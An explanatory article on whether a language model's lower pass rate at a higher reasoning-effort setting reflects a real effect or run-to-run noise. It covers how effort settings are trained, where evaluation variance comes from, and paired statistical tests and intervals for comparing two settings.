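# When a model's pass rate falls as reasoning effort rises: real effect or noise?

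## Reasoning effort, pass rates and why scores vary between runs

Many large language models have a reasoning-effort setting, which changes how much a model reasons and acts before it finishes. At a higher setting, a model usually generates more text before its answer, and a model that works as an agent, running commands and editing files in a loop, usually takes more steps. Users pay for the extra text and wait for it, and they expect more correct answers. They get them on most benchmarks, the fixed sets of test problems that developers use to compare models, but published results contain exceptions. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol once on each of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of work in a computer terminal. The model solved 76 tasks at "high" and 73 at the next setting up, "xhigh".

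A drop of three tasks may mean that more effort harms this model on this kind of work, or it may be chance, since the system is partly random. To tell which, we need to know what the effort setting does and how much scores vary between runs with the same settings.

### What an effort setting does

OpenAI describes its effort parameter as a guide to how much a model thinks during a task. The values depend on the model and can include none, minimal, low, medium, high, xhigh and max. Anthropic describes effort on its Claude models as control over how many tokens (words or word fragments) a response uses. According to Anthropic's *What does Claude's effort setting control*, raising effort leads to longer thinking, more tool calls and more checking of finished work, and the company calls the setting a "behavioral signal". Neither company's setting fixes the amount of computation. According to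 Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, Claude skips thinking on simple tasks at low effort and has no constraint on the length of its thinking at max.

Effort labels don't mean the same thing on every model. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 quickstart* lists only low, high and max, so "high" is the middle setting there, while some OpenAI models have two settings above it. Raising effort also affects length differently from model to model. DeepSeek sets its model's effort with a number from 1 to 100, and its technical report *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) shows that answers became 2.0 to 3.1 times as long on each of eight reasoning benchmarks when the number rose from 25 to 100. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) reports that two other models reasoned at about equal length at low and high effort on arithmetic problems, with only a small difference on most other tasks, and concludes that the parameter worked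 more like an upper limit than a dial. If two settings produce nearly the same amount of text and the same actions, effort is unlikely to explain a gap between their scores, so it makes sense to compare token counts before pass rates.

### How developers train and enforce it

The setting is usually given to the model as text in its prompt. OpenAI's open gpt-oss models, for example, receive the line "Reasoning effort: high" in the system prompt, the instructions that come before a user's request. Such a line has a predictable effect only if the model has been trained to associate it with a behaviour. *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, by the machine-learning author Raschka, surveys how developers of open-weight models do this. OpenAI has not published its method, and Raschka's account of it is an educated guess based on gpt-oss.

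One approach is to fine-tune the model on worked examples of the desired length. NVIDIA taught Nemotron 3 Ultra its medium-effort mode from examples that a gpt-oss model had generated at medium effort. The other approach is reinforcement learning, in which the model generates several answers to a problem, a checker scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Developers penalize length and vary the penalty with the effort label. Raschka reports that Moonshot AI set a token budget for each problem when training Kimi K3. On simple checkable tasks, a correct answer within the budget earned +1, a wrong one earned 0, and any answer over the budget earned −1. The company trained a max-effort version with a generous budget, then tightened the budget to produce the high-effort and low-effort versions. It repeated this for three kinds of work, then trained a single model to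 imitate all nine specialists. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a similar method used for an earlier model, with separate specialists for each effort mode. Each had its own length penalty and limit on context, the amount of text that a model can take into account at once.

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* gives the penalty as a formula. An answer with ℓ reasoning tokens at effort level b loses

min{ C, k(b) · ℓ / L }, where k(b) = k₀ · exp(−(b − b₀) / τ).

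Here L is a reference length, C is the maximum deduction for any answer, b₀ is the lowest effort level in training, and k₀ is the penalty rate for length at that level. The penalty rate falls exponentially as effort rises, by a factor of about 2.7 for each increase of τ in b. A model at low effort therefore gains by stopping early unless more reasoning would make it much more likely to be right, while at high effort even a small gain can make continuing worthwhile.

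Some systems also enforce a limit from outside the model. With Nemotron 3 Ultra, the client software can close the reasoning section near a chosen token count and make the model answer from its reasoning so far. NVIDIA trained the model for this on reasoning cut off at random points. Alibaba's Qwen3 can also answer after such an interruption, though it was not specifically trained to do so. Unlike a learned tendency to be brief, a cut-off of this kind can stop a model halfway through a correct solution.

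### Why a higher setting can do worse on a task

In an idealised version of this training, more effort would never hurt. Let p(ℓ) be the probability that a model solves a particular task after ℓ reasoning tokens, and let c be the price per token, which is lower at higher effort. The ideal model picks the length that maximises p(ℓ) − cℓ. Suppose it picks ℓ₁ at the higher price c₁ and ℓ₂ at the lower price c₂. Cheaper tokens never make a shorter answer the better choice, so ℓ₂ is at least ℓ₁. And because ℓ₂ is the best choice at price c₂,

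p(ℓ₂) ≥ p(ℓ₁) + c₂(ℓ₂ − ℓ₁) ≥ p(ℓ₁).

The pass probability is therefore at least as high at higher effort as at lower effort, whatever the shape of p. Even if reasoning beyond some point lowered the chance of passing, the ideal model would stop before that point.

Real models fall short of this in several ways. A model has no access to p(ℓ) for a task it has not seen, so it settles on a length that worked well on average over the training tasks. That average can improve while some tasks get worse, and no term in the reward prevents this. DeepSeek's training compares each answer only with other answers to the same problem at the same effort level, and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* states explicitly that the training does not directly compare answers across levels. If an update left the model worse at effort 100 than at effort 50 on some problem, no part of the reward would measure that difference.

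The effort label can also change what a model does, not only how long it works. Sun and colleagues found that agents at higher effort spent a larger share of their work on verification and more often looked for an existing solution instead of working one out. A strategy that suits one task can fail on another. DeepSeek's researchers list changes of strategy, randomness in generation and differing numbers of agent turns among the reasons why measured behaviour may depart from their formula.

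Their results fit this picture. The average score on the eight reasoning benchmarks rose from 67.1% at effort 25 to 76.3% at effort 100, and they report no benchmark on which accuracy fell as effort increased. They also tested the model on two agent benchmarks with three harnesses each. A harness is the software that runs a model on the tasks, including its tools, limits and grading. Output length rose with effort in all six combinations. Pass rates also rose overall, but in most combinations they had plateaus and dips at intermediate settings. This is in tension with the claim in the body of the same report that accuracy on software-engineering tasks improves monotonically. The dips might be real weaknesses of particular settings or they might be noise, and one point per setting is not enough to tell which.

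### Tasks, runs and pass rates

A task is one benchmark item that a model passes or fails. A run is either one attempt at a task or one attempt at every task in the benchmark. The pass rate is the share of attempts that pass. Papers often call it pass@1, and many compute it from a single run.

Pass@k, for k greater than 1, is something else: the share of tasks on which at least one of k attempts passes. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, use the standard way of estimating it from a larger number of attempts. If a model passes a task in c of m attempts, that task contributes

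1 − (m − c choose k) / (m choose k),

which is the chance that k attempts picked at random from the m include at least one success. A task with 3 successes in 10 attempts contributes 0.30 to the pass rate and 0.92 to pass@5. The same paper also reports the share of tasks on which all k attempts pass. For one of its agents the pass rate was 34.4%, the share of tasks with at least one success in five was 52.9%, and the share with five successes in five was 15.5%.

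The choice of measure can reverse a comparison between effort settings. Suppose that a model at low effort always passes half the tasks and never passes the rest, while at high effort it passes each task in 40% of attempts. Moving from low to high effort then lowers the pass rate from 50% to 40% but raises pass@5 from 50% to 92%.

### Three things that "the pass rate fell" can mean

GPT-5.6-sol solved 76 Terminal-Bench tasks at the lower reasoning effort and 73 at xhigh. We can say that its observed score was lower at xhigh without any statistics, because that claim only describes attempts that already took place.

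A stronger reading is that the model's expected score on this benchmark fell. The expected score at each setting is the average of the model's probabilities of passing each of the 89 tasks. If it fell, xhigh would score lower on average over a great many repetitions of both settings on these same tasks. One run at each setting is weak evidence for this. Running the same tasks more times would give better evidence, without the need for new tasks.

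The strongest claim is that xhigh has a lower expected score on terminal tasks of this kind in general, of which the 89 tasks are a sample. Establishing this requires more tasks, not just more runs of the same ones. If the benchmark happens to include several tasks that suit xhigh badly, the drop will persist over a thousand runs but would not appear on a different set of terminal tasks. People choosing a setting for their own work usually need to know whether this general claim is true, but a leaderboard normally gives only the observed scores.

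The expected score depends on both the model and the harness, so a fall in it isn't enough to identify the cause. The score will drop if the harness stops long runs early or if the grader penalises extra work, even when the model reasons as well as before.

The same care applies to single tasks. Sun and colleagues count "lost tasks", which a model solved at a lower setting but not at a higher one. They describe these as observed reversals, "not established decreases in task-specific success probabilities". In one example, Inkling, a model from Thinking Machines Lab, made four attempts at each question of GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Sun and colleagues counted a question as solved if any attempt succeeded. Going from low to medium effort brought a net gain of 16 questions, but on five questions that low effort had solved, all four attempts at medium failed. Such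 losses can occur by chance. If a model has a 30% chance of answering a question correctly on each attempt at both settings, it has a 76% chance of at least one success in four attempts and a 24% chance of none. The question will therefore appear as a lost task about 18% of the time, even though the model hasn't changed. A benchmark with a few dozen questions of that difficulty would produce five lost tasks by chance alone.

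### Why the same configuration scores differently each time

The most familiar cause of variation between runs is token sampling. At each step, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. The temperature parameter controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens. At temperature 0, the software always takes the most probable token, which in principle makes the output repeatable.

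Evaluators often cannot set the temperature of current models. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol reject any temperature setting, according to the documentation for Inspect, an evaluation framework from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Moonshot AI fixes the temperature of Kimi K3 at 1.0.

Temperature 0 does not give identical output in practice. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the last digits of the sum. For example, in double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) give slightly different results. A model server processes many users' requests in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. When two candidate tokens are almost equally probable, a difference in the last digit can change which one the model selects. Bjarnason and colleagues, drawing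 on earlier research, name floating-point precision, parallel computation, hardware-specific optimisation and batching as sources of this variation. An evaluator's results therefore depend partly on other users' requests at the time, even when the evaluator sends the same request twice.

When a model works as an agent, its scores can also vary because of its environment. A package server may time out, a web search may return different pages, or a test may run slowly because the machine is busy. DeepSeek runs thousands of sandboxes, the isolated environments agents work in, on each physical machine. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* warns that this density can distort time-sensitive evaluations, and the company built a priority class to protect them from background load.

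Grading can also make scores vary. Unit tests usually give the same result on the same code, though a test that depends on timing may not. Language models often grade essays, reports and open-ended answers. Their verdicts also come from sampled tokens, so the same grader can pass an answer once and fail the identical answer the next time.

Repetition deals with some of these causes better than others. Token sampling affects each attempt separately, so its effect averages out over many attempts. A slow server or a changed website can affect every attempt made around the same time. If an evaluator runs all the low-effort attempts on Monday and all the high-effort attempts on Tuesday, a disturbance on Tuesday will look like an effect of effort that is consistent across runs. Alternating the two settings over the same period avoids this.

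### How one early difference changes a long run

A model generates each token from all of the text before it, so once two runs differ by one token, every later probability is slightly different. In an agent, the difference soon spreads to the commands it issues and the output they return.

Bjarnason and colleagues compared pairs of runs on the same task and found that the first difference nearly always came within the first 1% of the run. For DeepSWE-preview, the median position of the first differing token was 5 at the model's usual temperature and 56 at temperature 0. For Qwen3-32B, it was 9 at the usual temperature and 32 at temperature 0. Temperature 0 thus delayed the split by a few dozen tokens in runs of thousands of tokens.

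One example is a task from Django, a web framework, that asks the agent to add a method to the Paginator class. Two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 produced the same 93 tokens of reasoning. At the 94th, the first run continued with a plan to search for the class and the second with a plan to check the Django source code. The two phrases mean almost the same thing, but the first run then guessed a file path and searched only that file, while the second searched a whole directory and so read more of the code. The second run passed, while the first found the right file but put the new method in the wrong place, broke the Python syntax and failed.

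On a pass-or-fail task, the variance of the result is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of passing, so it is largest at p = 0.5 and zero at p = 0 or 1. Higher effort therefore makes a score noisier only if it moves more tasks towards p = 0.5. If it turns uncertain passes into reliable ones, the score becomes steadier. Higher effort does make runs longer, and the paper suggests that longer runs amplify variance, but its experiments do not test that. It also does not follow from early divergence alone, since two runs can take entirely different routes and both pass.

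### How large the variation is

The same study provides one of the largest direct measurements for agents. Bjarnason and colleagues used SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 real software issues whose fixes are graded by unit tests. They combined three open-weight models with two harnesses and two temperatures, and ran each of the 12 combinations ten times, for a total of 60,000 agent runs. One of the models, DeepSWE-preview, is unrelated to the benchmark called DeepSWE. The table shows the mean pass rate and the standard deviation between runs, a measure of how far a typical run lies from the mean.

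| Model | Harness | Usual temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 16.4% ± 0.7 | 16.4% ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 23.9% ± 1.4 | 22.3% ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 31.4% ± 1.0 | 20.4% ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 34.4% ± 1.5 | 19.2% ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 63.5% ± 1.1 | 63.8% ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2 | R2E-Gym | 34.9% ± 1.5 | 35.4% ± 1.7 |

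The gap between the best and worst of ten identical runs was between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points. Devstral-2 on nano-agent at temperature 0 had the widest gap, with single runs scoring from 60.6% to 66.6%. The paper's abstract reports standard deviations above 1.5 points even at temperature 0. That is true of three of the six combinations, and the six range from 1.0 to 1.8 points. ReasonBENCH, a benchmark built around repeated runs, also found that the variance persists at temperature 0.

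No combination became steadier at temperature 0, and several look noisier. The added noise may be chance, since ten runs can estimate a standard deviation only to within about a quarter of its value. The change in DeepSWE-preview's scores is far too large to be chance; on nano-agent, it lost 11 points at temperature 0. An evaluator who sets the temperature to 0 to get a cleaner comparison may therefore be measuring a noticeably weaker system, and still has to repeat the runs.

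Independent luck on each task would produce about this much spread. If all 500 tasks had the same 34.4% chance of success, the standard deviation would be 2.1 points. The measured value is smaller, at 1.5 points, because many tasks are nearly certain to pass or nearly certain to fail, and these add little variation. Hidden instability in the agents isn't needed to explain the spread. A difference of 2 or 3 points between two single runs on a benchmark of this size is unremarkable.

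Scores on smaller benchmarks vary much more. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested nine small models, of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, on mathematics problems with 20 different random seeds (the numbers that start the random draws). AIME'24, a set of competition problems, has only 30 questions, so one answer moves the score by 3.3 points. They report a standard deviation between seeds of 5 to 15 points, although no figure for AIME'24 in their table of standardised results is above 8.9. A distilled 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 28.7% ± 4.8 on AIME'24 and 84.9% ± 0.3 on MATH500, which has 500 questions. They recommend at least ten seeds for a benchmark as small as AIME'24.

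These models are old and weak by the standards of late 2026, so their standard deviations do not apply to current models. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* includes a score of 100% on AIME 2026, and the score of a model that passes every question on every attempt does not vary. But if a current model passes a few of the 30 questions on some attempts and fails them on others, its score will still move in steps of 3.3 points, because each question is worth one-thirtieth of the total.

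Hochlehnert and colleagues also found that longer answers were more often wrong, even among answers that finished well within the length limit. They compared answers at a fixed configuration, where harder questions tend to produce both longer reasoning and more errors, so the pattern does not show that making a model reason for longer on a given question lowers its chance of getting it right.

They also ran the same models on five computing clusters. Scores on AIME'24 differed by up to 8 points for one model and 6 for another, even after averaging over several seeds. Swapping the evaluation software didn't change one model's score but changed another's from 22.2% to 17.7%. With so few questions and only three seeds in the software test, some of this variation is probably sampling noise again. A comparison of two effort settings can easily avoid the rest by using the same machines and software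 version for both.

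## Error bars and tests for a drop between two effort settings

Using the same machines and software for both settings removes some of the variation between two scores. The scores still vary because token sampling is random and because they depend on which tasks the benchmark happens to include. A simple statistical model shows how much each of these two sources contributes to an apparent drop.

### The variance of a drop

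Suppose a benchmark has n tasks, and an evaluator runs each of them K times at a lower effort setting and K times at a higher one. Task i has probability pᵢ of passing at lower effort and qᵢ at higher effort. The evaluator never sees these probabilities, only the shares of runs that passed, p̂ᵢ and q̂ᵢ. The observed drop is the average difference between them:

D = (1/n) Σ (p̂ᵢ − q̂ᵢ).

A positive D means that higher effort scored worse.

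Imagine first that the evaluator repeats the whole experiment on the same tasks. A single run at lower effort has variance pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), and averaging K independent runs divides this by K. The same holds at higher effort, and the two variances add because the runs are independent. Averaging over the n tasks then gives the run part of the variance:

(mean of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + mean of qᵢ(1 − qᵢ)) / (nK).

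Now imagine that the evaluator also draws n new tasks each time. Even with unlimited runs, the average of pᵢ − qᵢ would change from one draw to the next, because effort helps more on some tasks than on others and may hurt on a few. This adds a task part, Var(pᵢ − qᵢ)/n, and the total is

Var(D) = Var(pᵢ − qᵢ)/n + (mean of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + mean of qᵢ(1 − qᵢ)) / (nK).

The standard error of the drop, the typical distance between the observed drop and the true one, is the square root of this variance. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) derives the same expression for comparing two models. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calls the task part "data noise" and the run part "prediction noise".

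How hard a task is doesn't appear in the task part at all, provided it is equally hard at both settings. Only differences in the effect of effort count. Take an invented benchmark of 100 tasks whose pass probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 at each setting, with a correlation of 0.9 between pᵢ and qᵢ. The mean of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) is then 1/6 at each setting, and Var(pᵢ − qᵢ) is only 1/60. The standard errors of the drop, in percentage points, are:

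| Runs per setting | Run part only | Both parts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.8 | 5.9 |
| 5 | 2.6 | 2.9 |
| 20 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 1.3 |

### Which error bar fits which claim

For a claim about the expected score on this benchmark, the standard error includes only the run part. For a claim about tasks like these, it includes both parts, and no number of runs can push it below the task part. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a publication of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), makes the same distinction between "benchmark accuracy" and "generalized accuracy". Two effort settings may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, as NIST's summary, *New Report*, points out for two models.

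A confidence interval that reflects only variation between runs is right for a claim about the benchmark's own tasks, but wrong for a claim that extends beyond those tasks, which is what most readers have in mind. Wang calls the intervals in the paper that introduced Terminal-Bench incorrect because they reflect only this variation, but that is too strong as a general rule for error bars.

The task part also assumes that the tasks are a random sample from a larger population, but benchmark authors usually pick tasks by hand or take recent ones. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that their own tasks, the 100 newest free problems on the programming site LeetCode, are not a random sample, and they report intervals with and without that assumption.

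Repeated runs usually help more when comparing two similar models than when estimating one model's score. Zhou and colleagues ran 16 models five times on 99 of those problems and found that even unlimited repetition would narrow the confidence interval of a typical model's score by only 14%. About 80% of the problems had the same pass-or-fail result on all five runs, so there was little run noise to remove. Most of the variance in one model's score comes from differences in task difficulty, Var(pᵢ), and most of that cancels in a difference between two similar systems. Wang compared pairs of models on many benchmarks and found that the run part of the standard error is usually larger than the task part, so repetition helps a great deal. For two training runs that started from the same checkpoint, Wang found that the task part was about one-sixth as large as the run part.

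A model probably solves similar tasks at two effort settings, so repeated runs are worthwhile. This is an inference, and it would not hold for a model whose strategy changes so much with effort that it solves quite different tasks at each setting.

### Why overlapping error bars do not show that two settings are equal

Charts of benchmark results usually give each setting its own error bar, and readers tend to take overlapping bars to mean there is no difference. Suppose a model scores about 60% on 500 tasks at both settings, with one run each. Each score has a standard error of 2.2 points, so its 95% confidence interval extends 4.3 points (1.96 standard errors) either way. The bars overlap unless the scores are at least 8.6 points apart.

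That is too strict, because both scores are unlikely to err by the full length of their bars in opposite directions at once. For independent scores, the standard error of the difference is √(SE₁² + SE₂²), which here is 3.1 points, so a gap of 6.1 points is already significant at the 5% level. When both settings attempt the same tasks, the scores are usually correlated, and the formula becomes

SE = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r · SE₁ · SE₂),

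where r is the correlation between the two settings' results across tasks. With r = 0.5, a gap of 4.3 points is enough, half of what the overlap rule demands.

Wang's measurements suggest that a correlation of 0.5 is a reasonable guess for single runs. On many benchmarks, the standard error of the difference between two models was about the same as that of one model's score. For a reader who has only a chart, a rough rule is that a gap longer than one arm of a single error bar deserves attention, provided that the bar includes the uncertainty from the choice of tasks.

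*Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026) compared two methods on the same 635 rules. Its individual scores were uncertain by 15 to 25 points, but a paired test found a gain of 24.3 points for one model, with a p-value below 0.001. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) compared 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard and found that a paired analysis typically needed less than half as many questions as an unpaired one. Kotawala attributes the unpaired formula to Miller, whose sample-size formula assumes pairing, but this error doesn't affect the comparison.

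Miller's illustration also needs a correction. When two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, pairing reduces the variance by half, not by one-third as stated there. With the given variances of 1/12 and covariance of 1/24, the variance of the difference falls from 1/6 to 1/12.

Pairing and repetition strengthen each other. On the invented 100-task benchmark, pairing cuts the standard error only from 7.1 to 5.9 points with one run per setting, because run noise hides much of the correlation between the settings. With ten runs, pairing cuts it from 4.5 to 2.2. Wang reports a similar pattern for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. A typical pair of models must differ by 11 points to reach significance without pairing or averaging over runs, by 8 points with either one alone, and by 2 to 4 points with both.

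### The paired standard error and McNemar's test

An evaluator with results for each task does not need to estimate r. Let dᵢ = p̂ᵢ − q̂ᵢ be the drop on task i and D the average of these drops. The paired standard error is

SE = √( Σ (dᵢ − D)² / (n(n − 1)) ).

It covers both the task part and the run part, so it suits claims about tasks like these. It works for any number of runs per task, including one.

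Here is an invented example with ten tasks and one run per setting:

| Task | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower effort | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass | fail | fail |
| Higher effort | pass | pass | pass | pass | fail | fail | fail | fail | fail | fail |

The score falls from 80% to 40%. The drop dᵢ is 1 on tasks 5 to 8 and 0 on the other six, so the mean drop D is 0.4. The squared deviations from D sum to 4 × 0.36 + 6 × 0.16 = 2.4, and the standard error is √(2.4/90) = 0.163. The usual 95% interval, D ± 1.96 SE, runs from 8 to 72 points and excludes zero.

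McNemar's exact test gives a more cautious answer. It uses only the discordant tasks, those that pass at one setting and fail at the other. If effort makes no difference to any task, a discordant task is equally likely to be a loss or a gain, just as a coin is equally likely to land on either side. With b losses and c gains, the two-sided p-value is twice the probability that b + c fair coins produce a split at least this lopsided in the observed direction:

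p = 2 × Σ C(b + c, j) / 2^(b + c), summed over j from 0 to the smaller of b and c,

where C(b + c, j) is the number of ways to choose j items from b + c. (If the result exceeds 1, the p-value is 1.)

In the example, b is 4 and c is 0, so p = 2 × 1/16 = 0.125. Four tosses of a fair coin all land the same way one time in eight, which is not rare. If higher effort had also solved task 9, there would be four losses and one gain, and p would be 2 × (1 + 5)/32 = 0.375. With no gains, p falls below 0.05 only when there are at least six losses.

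The interval and the exact test disagree because the interval relies on a normal approximation, which is inaccurate with only ten tasks. The disagreement mostly disappears on large benchmarks. Wang shows that the paired standard error, the bootstrap and the sign test all lead to roughly the same statistic, (b − c)/√(b + c). The sign test uses the same coin-tossing logic as McNemar's test.

Tasks with the same result at both settings don't affect McNemar's p-value. On the 20 problems in *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026), for example, a new method solves eight that the comparison method fails, and fails one that the comparison method solves. The p-value, 2 × (1 + 9)/512 = 0.039, depends only on those nine problems. Adding a thousand problems that both methods solve would shrink the gain from 35 percentage points to less than one without changing the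 p-value.

### Several runs per task

McNemar's test needs one result per task and setting. When an evaluator has several, the paired standard error still works on the task averages. The clustered bootstrap is an alternative that makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution:

1. Draw n tasks at random from the benchmark's n tasks, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
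2. For each task drawn, keep all of its runs at both settings.
3. Compute the drop on this resampled benchmark.
4. Repeat several thousand times and take the range that holds the middle 95% of the drops.

Keeping each task's runs together preserves the pairing and the similarity between runs of the same task. The task averages already contain run noise, so the interval reflects both that noise and the variation between tasks. Zhou and colleagues also resample the runs within each drawn task, which counts some of the run noise twice and makes the interval slightly too wide.

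For a claim about the benchmark itself, the tasks should stay fixed. The standard error then comes from the spread between runs of the same task:

SE = √( Σ (p̂ᵢ(1 − p̂ᵢ) + q̂ᵢ(1 − q̂ᵢ)) / (n²(K − 1)) ).

This requires at least two runs per setting. With a single run, an evaluator can't tell a task that always fails at higher effort from one that happened to fail once.

A common mistake is to treat every attempt as an independent result. Sun and colleagues, for instance, made ten attempts at each of the 30 problems of AIME 2026. That gives 300 results per setting, but the tenth attempt at a problem the model always solves adds no information about other problems. The intraclass correlation measures how alike the attempts at one task are:

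ρ = Var(pᵢ) / (Var(pᵢ) + mean of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)).

The correlation between attempts at the same task, ρ, is 1 if every task always passes or always fails, and 0 if all tasks have the same pass probability. When a score from K attempts at each of n tasks is used to estimate performance on new tasks, treating the nK attempts as independent understates the score's variance by a factor of 1 + (K − 1)ρ, called the design effect.

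Zhou and colleagues measured a median ρ of 0.744. At that value, ten attempts at each of 30 problems have a design effect of 7.7, so the 300 attempts carry about as much information as 39 independent ones. For a model that scores 60%, the pooled calculation gives a standard error of 2.8 points, but the correct figure is 7.8 for new problems and 1.4 for these 30 problems. Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern in their own data, where pooled intervals were about half the correct width for new problems and twice the correct width for the fixed set.

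For a drop between two settings, pooling also discards the pairing, which makes the standard error too large. Treating runs of the same task as independent has the opposite effect. On the invented 100-task benchmark, the two errors happen to cancel at ten runs per setting. With 20 runs the pooled standard error is 13% too small, and with fewer than ten it is too large. The paired calculation is just as easy, so an evaluator has no reason to rely on the errors cancelling.

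Pooling is common even among researchers who warn against it. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues note in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* that pooled attempts violate the assumption of independence, but their standard error formula still divides by the total number of attempts. *GYROval* (2026) uses the general name for this error, pseudoreplication.

The measurements by Mustahsan and colleagues are still useful because they show how much ρ varies. On GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants that use tools, ρ ranged from 0.30 to 0.77 across two models and three difficulty levels, with 64 attempts per question. Estimates from few attempts were too high. For GPT-4o on the hardest level, the estimate was 0.43 with two attempts per question and 0.30 with 64. This is probably partly because Mustahsan and colleagues estimated Var(pᵢ) from the spread of the task averages, which run noise inflates.

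The same bias affects estimates of Var(pᵢ − qᵢ), and it matters more there because the true value is often small. Wang corrects for it by subtracting the run noise from the spread of the task averages. In a test with five answers to each question of a mathematics benchmark, the uncorrected estimate was off by about 70%, and adding questions did not reduce the error.

Keller and colleagues propose a type of regression called the generalized linear mixed model. In its simplest form, the log-odds of a pass are the sum of a language model's ability and a task's difficulty, and task difficulties follow a normal distribution. They fitted such regressions to results from 22 language models on three benchmarks and obtained narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simpler methods gave, but their approach makes more assumptions. An analyst using it to compare effort settings should let the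 effect of effort vary by task. A regression with a single effort effect assumes that effort shifts the log-odds equally on every task, and its interval will be too narrow if that is false.

### Tasks that share a source

Tasks can resemble one another, just as attempts do. Several questions may concern the same passage, and several software issues may come from the same repository. Miller accounts for this by computing the standard error from whole groups of related tasks, which tripled it for DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage. The 635 rules in the workflow study also belong to a smaller number of scenarios, but McNemar's test treats the rules as independent, so its p-values are probably too small.

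Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, found that the score on 100 template-generated mathematics problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when ten problems came from each of ten templates. Repositories matter much less. On SWE-Bench-Verified, whose tasks come from 12 repositories, differences between repositories accounted for a median of 3.4% of the variance in results. With 40 tasks per repository, though, even this small correlation gives a design effect of 2.3, so the standard error for generalizing to new repositories is about 1.5 times what it would be if the tasks were independent.

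Qiu measured single scores, but the error bar on a drop between two effort settings depends on whether effort has a similar effect on tasks from the same repository. That similarity could be quite different from the similarity in single scores.

Resampling whole groups works only when there are enough groups. In Qiu's tests, nominal 95% intervals from this method contained the true score 85% of the time with ten templates and 53% with two repositories. *GYROval* cites a rule of thumb of at least 50 groups, and it also cites error rates of 8% to 12% for nominal 5% tests with 11 to 20 groups. When a benchmark has 30 problems with ten attempts each, the problems are the groups, so its bootstrap interval is also likely to be somewhat too narrow.

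### Small benchmarks: Wilson, exact and Bayesian methods

Miller recommends standard errors based on the central limit theorem, according to which the average of many independent results is approximately normally distributed. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that many current benchmarks are too small for this approximation. For a single score, the formula √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n) gives a standard error of zero if a model passes 10 tasks out of 10. If it passes 8 out of 10, the 95% interval runs from 55% to 105%.

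The Wilson interval avoids both problems. For an observed pass rate p̂ on n tasks with one run each, and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is

( p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²) ) ) / (1 + z²/n).

The 95% Wilson interval is 49% to 94% for 8 passes out of 10, and 72% to 100% for 10 out of 10. It applies to a single score on independent tasks. An evaluator shouldn't use it for 300 attempts at 30 problems, because repeated attempts at the same problem aren't independent, or compare two such intervals to test for a drop.

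Bowyer and colleagues simulated tens of thousands of benchmark results with known true pass rates and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. With 100 tasks, nominal 95% intervals from the central limit theorem contained it 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which are computed by resampling the results, were also too narrow on small benchmarks. Wilson intervals and simple Bayesian intervals came close to 95% at every benchmark size they tried.

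A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a distribution that describes how plausible each pass rate is before the test, and updates it with the results. With a uniform prior and S passes in n tasks, the updated distribution is Beta(1 + S, 1 + n − S), and its middle 95% is the 95% credible interval. For two models tested on the same tasks, Bowyer and colleagues add a correlation between the models' results and compute the interval by simulation.

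A Bayesian result is also easier to interpret. A 95% credible interval has a 95% probability of containing the true value, given the prior, whereas a 95% confidence interval comes from a method whose intervals contain the true value in 95% of repetitions. In the ten-task example, with a uniform prior for the chance that a discordant task is a loss, four losses and no gains give a probability of 1 − (1/2)⁵, or 97%, that losses are more likely than gains.

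That figure seems much more convincing than a p-value of 0.125, and much of the difference comes from the prior. Under a uniform prior, effort is as likely to hurt as to help, but on most benchmarks it helps. A prior that reflected this would give a lower probability. The simulations also favour the Bayesian methods somewhat, because the true pass rates were drawn from the same uniform distribution that those methods use as their prior. Bowyer and colleagues repeated the tests with mismatched distributions and found that the Bayesian intervals still generally did at least as well as the standard ones.

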